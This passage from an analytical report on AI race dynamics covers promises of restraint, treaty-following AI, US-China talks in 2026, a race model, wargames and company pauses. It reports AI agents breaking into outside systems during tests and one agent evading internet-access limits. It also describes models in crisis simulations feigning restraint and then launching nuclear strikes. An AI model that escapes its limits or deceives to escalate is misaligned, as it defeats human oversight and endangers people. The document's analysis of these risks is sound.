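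The largest difference is that people did all the work in these cases. The Kaqchikels could turn against the Spaniards, many Indian soldiers mutinied against the East India Company in 1857, and Fuchs could give away the design of the bomb. Each of them weakened a dominant power by refusing to serve its interests. If obedient AI systems replaced soldiers, researchers and officials, a leader would not have this weakness.

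If the systems disobeyed their instructions, the closest precedent might be Cortés. McCaa notes that Cortés was licensed to explore and to bring back captives, but not to conquer or settle. He ignored those limits, then wrote long letters to Emperor Charles V to justify what he had done. Charles was an ocean away, had few other sources of information and stood to gain a great deal from the conquest. In 1522 he made Cortés governor of New Spain.

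## Could a leading state credibly promise restraint?

A state that was about to gain a decisive lead could try to prevent an attack by promising to leave its rivals alone. In the earlier example of states A and B, A can't rely on such a promise from B because B will soon be strong enough to break it. The promise would be credible only if, even after becoming far stronger, B couldn't break it, would lose more than it gained by breaking it, or couldn't break it without A noticing early enough to respond.

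In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might credibly promise restraint, meaning that it would not threaten the survival of other countries even if its AI made this easy. They don't claim that restraint is the best way to prevent a war, and they leave aside alternatives such as keeping rivals evenly matched or not building superintelligence. They respond to the complaint that restraint would be a concession to adversaries by arguing that a preventive war would be extremely damaging even if the United States won it.

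### How much reassurance a rival needs

Suppose a rival would lose 20 units from a preventive war and 100 from domination by the leader. The rival is better off waiting if it puts the chance of domination below 20 per cent. Domination requires that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader gains it, and that the leader uses it. If the rival puts these chances at 50, 60 and 80 per cent in turn, the overall chance is 24 per cent, and it attacks. If the leader's promises reduce the last figure to 60 per cent, the overall chance falls to 18 per cent, and the rival waits. But a rival that felt certain of the first two conditions would attack unless it put the chance that the leader would use its advantage below 20 per cent.

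Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion without these figures. Reassurance is very hard if rivals are confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. Reassurance is much more useful if rivals are unsure, which Patell and Guest consider more realistic. A rival might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to last until it did.

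This uncertainty might not last. An intelligence explosion in one country would make its rivals more confident that a decisive advantage was possible and that they would not get it. Promises of restraint that had been enough to reassure them while AI progress was slow could then stop reassuring them within months.

Patell and Guest describe two further difficulties, which they call the power shift problem and the type shift problem. The first is that a penalty that looks large today might mean little to a country that superintelligence had made vastly richer and stronger. The second is that a government's intentions can change. A new president may not share the last one's views, and a cautious president may become less cautious once domination is possible. For example, the United States joined a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018, after a change of president.

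### Making betrayal expensive

A leading state might try to prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice in advance, such as scrapping some of its weapons. Patell and Guest use a game-theoretic model to show why this would prove very little. Suppose the state would lose 20 units of value in a war, and domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive state but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state would give up as much as 20 to avoid war. An aggressive state would give up as much as 70, because it would avoid the war and also get its chance to dominate, so it would match any sacrifice a restrained state was willing to make.

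A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise works better. With a penalty above 50, even an aggressive leader would keep its word, so the rival could trust the promise without learning which kind of leader it faced.

The usual penalty for breaking a public promise is a damaged reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Other governments punish a dishonest state by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a dominant state would need their cooperation less. Patell and Guest think reputational damage would still matter to such a state, since it might prefer to be admired rather than feared, but probably too little to make the promise credible.

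The leader could instead place valuable assets in escrow with an independent third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, the leader could wait until then before breaking its promise. Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to keep many of America's AI chips in a country it has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely while the promise held, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival.

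The deposit would have to grow with the economy. If the United States kept 30 per cent of its AI chips abroad, then doubled its total every year and installed all the new chips at home, less than 4 per cent would be abroad after three years. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The leader might also take its assets back by force, though it would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. The host would need to be willing to defy Washington, which makes a close American ally a poor choice.

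### Sharing income, ownership and control

A leader could also make peace more attractive by sharing the benefits of superintelligence. If the rival in the first example expected to receive 10 in shared income as long as the leader left it alone, it would tolerate a 27 per cent chance of domination instead of 20. But the leader could stop paying at any time. Money that the rival had already spent on power stations or hospitals would be harder to take back, so early payments would reassure it more than a promise of larger ones later.

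Access to AI raises the same problem. A company can cut off a foreign customer's access to its model in seconds, unless the customer runs a copy on its own chips. But giving rivals such copies would also give them the model's dangerous abilities and shrink the leader's advantage.

Under Nick Bostrom's 2025 proposal for "Open Global Investment", investors around the world, including foreign governments, could buy shares in the companies developing AGI. A Chinese fund with a large stake in an American company would profit from its success, which would give China a reason not to sabotage the company. Governments would not have to design a new international organisation first, because companies, shares and stock markets already exist.

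Foreign shareholders would depend mainly on the courts of the country where the company was based. That country's government could nationalise the company or stop it from paying dividends to foreigners. A Chinese investor would remember that the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Domestic shareholders might resist a general seizure of shares, but would have much less reason to resist one that affected only an adversary. Wide foreign ownership could therefore make sabotage less attractive during peaceful competition, but would give rivals little protection from a government that had decided to dominate them.

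A joint project would let partner countries place their own scientists and officials inside it, but Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows how easily a stronger partner can withdraw. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both governments chose to end it. Two years later Congress, which did not know about the agreement, passed a law that stopped most of the collaboration. Britain still built its own bomb by 1952, partly because its scientists had worked on the American one.

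The knowledge that British scientists took home protected Britain. Partners in an AI project might take home much less knowledge if AI systems did most of the research. They could instead ask for something physical, such as a share of the project's chips on their own territory. They could also split the digital key needed to run the leading model, so that no partner could run it alone. The strongest partner might still train a new model in secret, so joint control would also require inspections.

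### Inspecting data centres and chips

A rival would need to verify that the AI systems it knows about would be unable to help dominate it or would refuse to, and that no powerful systems exist elsewhere. Patell and Guest consider both claims difficult to establish with current methods.

To check a known system, inspectors would need to examine it closely, but its owner would want to hide the methods that made it so capable. Inspectors would also have to confirm repeatedly that nobody had altered the system, because anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

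Inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards to rule out secret systems. If a country had 20 million advanced AI chips and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, 200,000 could still be missing, which is enough for a very large data centre. Better software would make the problem worse, because a secret project could then do the same work with fewer chips.

Engineers have proposed building the limits into the chips, so that the hardware would block forbidden kinds of work. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this technology could take several years to develop. It would also leave older chips unrestricted unless their owners replaced them.

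An inspection agreement can't stop the leader from expelling the inspectors, but the expulsion would warn the rival, which is useful if the rival can respond in time. The 2015 nuclear deal, for example, was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments could react if Iran broke the rules. An AI agreement would need a similar margin between the day the inspectors left and the day the leader became too strong to resist. During an intelligence explosion, that margin might be only a few weeks unless the agreement also limited how much computing power the leader could use.

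### AI systems that uphold a treaty

If the leading state's power came from its AI, the best way to make the promise might be to build it into the AI. Developers already write model specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave. Patell and Guest suggest that these should include respect for other countries' sovereignty. Other researchers have proposed "treaty-following AI", which would refuse orders that violated a particular treaty. An American model of this kind would refuse to plan an attack on China's nuclear forces, even if the president asked.

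Even a weak restriction built into AI models would show that the United States still valued sovereignty, and officials would have to take awkward steps to remove it. A strong restriction would make domination impossible, but nobody knows how to build one, and users still find ways to make models do things their developers forbade. A model that obeyed its restrictions could also cause harm indirectly if it discovered a new material or sensor for peaceful purposes and ordinary engineers then turned the discovery into a weapon.

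The leader could also use a treaty-following model to build a successor that ignored the treaty. To prevent this, each model would have to refuse to help build any model without the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that such a chain of models would be hard to create and dangerous if it worked. People need to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be faulty, and a method that made respect for sovereignty permanent could also make a dictator's wishes permanent.

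In the AI Futures scenario, three AI systems avoid this problem by giving the treaty's enforcer control of most of the world's AI chips. A leader could not easily replace such a powerful enforcer, and would have little protection if it misread the treaty or had goals of its own.

Weapons could have limits too. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler for weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A leader could still cheat by faking an attack on itself, and an enemy could try to hide a real one. A missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Either way, restricted weapons would have to make up most of the leader's arsenal, and rivals would have to be sure that the leader was not building unrestricted ones.

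A harsher mechanism would punish the leading state automatically, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres if sensors detected it launching a first strike. The Iran deal contained a milder version, in which a complaint could bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop them. With military systems, a false alarm could leave an innocent country defenceless. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such mechanisms today, and are not sure that it should.

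### Restraints inside the American government

The measures the United States could adopt soonest are mostly domestic. Patell and Guest propose appointing commanders and officials with a record of respecting sovereignty, writing public rules for how the government uses AI, and giving Congress more information about secret weapons programmes. These measures partly address the danger that a president's intentions will change, because more people would have to change their minds before the government could act.

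Congress's power over war is the most important of these checks and has weakened over time. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits military action without Congress's approval. The Trump administration said it did not need approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before significant armed conflicts, defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A quick attack by machines might meet neither condition. Patell and Guest therefore want any new law to cover such attacks, as well as covert operations, which presidents can sometimes hide from most of Congress indefinitely.

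A future Congress could repeal these laws, and a president could break them. Some reforms might even alarm the rivals they were meant to reassure. If the Pentagon suddenly wrote strict rules for AI-designed weapons, China might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

The promise would also have to cover private companies, because rivals may not distinguish them from the state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the win as evidence of American national power. Patell and Guest believe several of these measures together might reassure a rival, though none would be enough alone.

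### Talks between the United States and China

Actual diplomacy has been much more modest. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that little cooperation followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to begin a dialogue on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The summit also produced a trade board, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* suggests that the board leaves out the hardest subjects, including advanced chips, AI and export controls.

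The U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), published during Xi's visit to Washington. After the visit, both governments announced further talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are nearly identical, but the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November" and China's State Council said "in November".

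The two governments differed more over the name of the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, said both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text called them the "AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name doesn't mean the governments were negotiating about machines far more capable than people.

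Trump publicly rejected restraint. He told reporters that the United States led China by at least a year, would not be "putting on brakes" and did not want to open up its work. His comments would have done little to reassure a Chinese official who already feared American domination. China did not want a slowdown either. Before the summit, when American AI companies were calling for slower development, a Carnegie Endowment scholar said in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that Beijing saw the idea as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

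By mid-November the incident channel was still not working, and the governments relied on direct contact between senior officials. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Bessent hoped to use the next summit, in Shenzhen, to agree on ways to warn each other about safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems. In the days before the summit, Washington signed a pact with nine partners to protect AI supply chains and tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Beijing objected to the chip rules.

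### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent gave the clearest account of what this might involve, telling CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted people to take part in any military decision that used AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved.

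The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention an agreement on military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that, at the same gathering, Trump said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi called for cooperation. More than a week later, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained how the military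 understanding would work or who would monitor it.

A rule that people must approve major attacks could prevent a war that began with a software error, but it would not reassure a government that feared the people giving the approval. The rule would still allow an American president to order a strike that disarmed China, or a Chinese leader to order an attack on American data centres. Nobody has said whether a cyberattack would count as a major attack.

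As far as is publicly known, the talks also produced no limits on training, no inspections of data centres, and no arrangement to share income or access. Neither government has promised to respect the other's independence if it builds superintelligence first. The two governments still openly disagree over chips. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the understanding did not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

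The talks could still make an attack less likely. An incident channel would let one government explain that an AI system had broken into the other's network by accident. Regular meetings would help each side learn whether its reassurances were believable. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own AI for its own security. This approach requires no trust between them, but it would not settle what the winner might do to the loser.

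Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen they would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and an unwritten understanding would not bind his successor.

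## Does competition push actors to escalate and neglect safety?

AI developers have to decide how careful to be while rivals are close behind, whatever governments promise one another. Precautions take time, so fear of losing a race could lead companies to skip them. The same fear could lead governments to take military risks.

### Why a close race could be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a contest between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that is equally bad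 for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When μ is 2, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as raising its capability by half of the full range.

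Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but its victory would be more dangerous. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams choose complete safety (1), but five teams choose only 0.4. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its victory risky.

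The table shows the probability of disaster that the formulas give when μ is 2.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, better-informed teams take more risks. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up and that e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.3, and it would prefer a 30 per cent chance of success to losing. The leader therefore cuts its own safety level to 0.2, where the runner-up can no longer gain by undercutting it. That leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A leader that was 1 ahead could choose complete safety and still win. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument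 that a large lead would leave time for safety checks, although the model leaves out what the winner might then do to the losers.

More information or more teams can sometimes make a race safer in the model. If hostility (e) is low and skill (μ) matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when teams know everyone's capability and 78 per cent when they know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners then and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

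Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring research methods that give risk-takers little advantage. Their result about information implies that arms control inspections could increase the danger if both sides remained free to compete, because inspectors would reveal how close the rivals were in the race. An agreement that also set minimum precautions would avoid this problem, provided that inspectors could check the precautions too.

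The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In practice, customers avoid unreliable products, and a company whose AI does damage may face lawsuits and investigations, so some precautions benefit the company that takes them. The teams in the model also compete only once, so they can't build trust or punish cheating. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model does show that well-informed people who all want to avoid a disaster could still run a very high risk of one.

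### What players did in wargames

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) analysed 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the race to advanced AI, played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Two teams act as the American and Chinese governments, and two as technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, openly or in secret, and a facilitator then decides what happens. The most advanced technology in the game is roughly equivalent to AGI. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

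Many players knew the subject well. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk.

Even so, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Players representing companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while putting most of their own research effort into making AI more capable. Near the end, they rushed to complete the safety research they had neglected.

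Governments and companies also stole models and research secrets from one another. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and in a few, somebody used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for chips led China to seize Taiwan's factories. The seizures slowed AI development but did not stop it.

Cooperation was rare and fragile. Players often didn't start negotiating until near the end of the game, when they had too little time to agree on terms that suited both governments. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat.

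The games that ended well generally involved early cooperation between states, and some included a pause before anyone reached AGI. The facilitators came to believe that an agreement to protect the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states was critical, because without one the losing side had a strong motive to attack. Such an agreement is similar to the promise of restraint that Patell and Guest examine.

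The games also suggest that secrecy can be dangerous. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that building up conventional forces seemed less destabilising than building up cyber forces, possibly because everyone could see the conventional forces. In the race model, however, teams are more careful when they know less about their rivals. That model leaves out surprise attacks, so a team has no reason to fear what its rivals might be hiding.

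The game's rules produced some of these results. Its designers arranged for companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments react too slowly was partly built into the game. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the analysis. They filled in a standard written record for only 17 of the 43 games.

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, by contrast, all the participants play senior American officials meeting during a sudden crisis involving AGI. The exercises can therefore show how officials might argue over a response, but not whether two rivals would drive each other towards war.

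### Why players are weak evidence about leaders

Unlike a president, a player who starts a nuclear war doesn't risk losing a country and a family. Real leaders also have to persuade generals, ministers and allies, who might object or cause delay. The 43 games took almost 200 hours in total, an average of less than five hours each, so players went through years of crises in an afternoon. They also knew the game would end, so they wouldn't have to live with a reputation for cheating or a rival's revenge.

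Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, so a game usually shows how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders. The facilitators observed that players in the Chinese roles took AI safety at least as seriously as players in the American ones, but this is weak evidence of how China's actual leaders would behave. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

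These weaknesses can bias the results in opposite directions. People may gamble more when nothing real is at stake, but players who worry about AI may be more cautious than real executives. Assuming that real leaders would be a little calmer therefore wouldn't correct the results. Wargames are more useful for discovering how a crisis could develop than for estimating its probability. For example, Intelligence Rising showed how a theft on the last turn could reduce a comfortable lead to a tie and set off a conflict that neither side had planned.

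### AI models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with AI models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

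On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an accident made an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

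At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks happened three times. Gemini launched one deliberately, and in the other two cases accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

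GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model, mostly by showing restraint while its opponent escalated, but it won 75 per cent of its games with a deadline. In one game it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns. Then, just before the deadline, it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an all-out attack. A state in a race to superintelligence could face a similar deadline if it expected to lose the ability to resist its rival.

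The scoring, however, rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won the game. Conceding would usually have lost territory, so refusing to concede was partly a sensible response to the rules. Some scenarios also included a statement that a model's opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the other differences between scenarios.

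AI models are poor substitutes for human leaders. Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although Payne warns that this record covers only 80 years and a small number of crises.

The results are more relevant to governments that might ask AI for advice. An AI adviser that seemed cautious in ordinary tests could recommend a nuclear strike when a deadline was near. The three models Payne tested are no longer the newest, so a government would have to test the model it planned to use and include deadlines in the tests.

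### Pauses and promises in 2026

Unlike the players of Intelligence Rising, AI companies sometimes paused training after safety incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed that its own models breached three organisations during tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

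OpenAI paused work on its models again in September after, by its account, an agent in a training run evaded limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models with software tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

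Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Companies promised to adopt only the evaluators, which did not require them to slow down. Anthropic committed to this measure whatever its competitors did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

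President Trump rejected a slowdown and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended but did not sign.

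Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that these controls work, and an independent board committee should oversee the process. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might later become law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets no common testing method and provides for no government-appointed auditor. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and a company that chooses a lenient one would have an advantage over competitors with stricter auditors. The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies may train or release models.

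Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that in June Trump also ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most advanced models before their public release. In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. Amodei's proposals of 30 November would go further by making such checks compulsory.

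### Can competitors afford to hold back?

The pauses are good evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI gave up computing time and a planned release while several rivals were close behind. No team had done this in 43 games of Intelligence Rising, although those teams were about to deploy AI much more powerful than OpenAI's models. The companies also published details of embarrassing failures, which let competitors and governments learn from them.

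A sceptic can reply that the companies gave up little by pausing. The pauses with a known length lasted only weeks. They also followed incidents that had damaged the companies' reputations, and OpenAI faced a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. An AI agent that attacks strangers' computers is a commercial liability as well as a danger, so a company focused entirely on profit might have paused too. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after it ended the hold on its largest training run. Google announced a new flagship model less than a week after OpenAI's September pause became public.

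Anthropic's rules support the sceptic. In February the company dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The race model predicts this behaviour, since a leader with a small margin can't take many precautions without losing its lead. Anthropic's executives may sincerely want a slower race but still refuse to slow down alone.

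A pause would also set a company back further as progress sped up. If AI research moved ten times faster, a company would lose as much progress in a two-week pause as it would in a 20-week pause now. Companies might therefore be least willing to stop during an intelligence explosion, when checking their systems mattered most. Rivals that stopped together would lose much less, but they would need a way to confirm that nobody had secretly carried on.

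The sceptic's case is stronger for the period near superintelligence, while the more hopeful reading fits the evidence about ordinary commercial competition. Companies have paused briefly after visible failures. It would be harder for them to pause long enough for a rival to take the lead, with no public incident to force the decision. The safeguards that companies accept now could still matter then, because an evaluator already working inside a company could warn the government before an accident.

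### The story of a race with China

American companies often argue that they can't slow down because China won't. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and his co-authors found that companies themselves promoted the story of a race with China. The story helps them because a government that fears losing is more likely to grant the favours that Carvalho describes.

The story of a race could also make the danger worse. In the race model with two teams that know each other's capabilities, raising hostility from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 23 to 42 per cent when μ is 2, even though neither team becomes more capable. Chinese officials who hear American executives talk about winning may conclude that they have to race, and their response would make the story more accurate. CNAS found that China's leaders do not treat AGI as the single goal of their AI policy, which suggests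 that the story exaggerates at least part of the rivalry.

Defenders of the race story reply that the rivalry is real. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, Chinese companies release models nearly as good as the best American ones, and neither government wants to slow down. Each country's armed forces would have reason to worry about the other's AI even if no executive had ever mentioned a race. In Intelligence Rising, the players representing China and its technology company usually worked as one team without being told to. That may reflect how China's government and companies work together, or only what Western players had heard about them.

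Companies can promote a story for their own benefit even when much of it is true. Their self-interest is a reason to discount what they say about China, but not to dismiss independent evidence such as Chinese spending on chips or the performance of Chinese models. Even if the rivalry is real, China might stop racing if the United States offered a limit that both sides could verify. China's current pace doesn't show whether it would, because it has not had to respond to such an offer.
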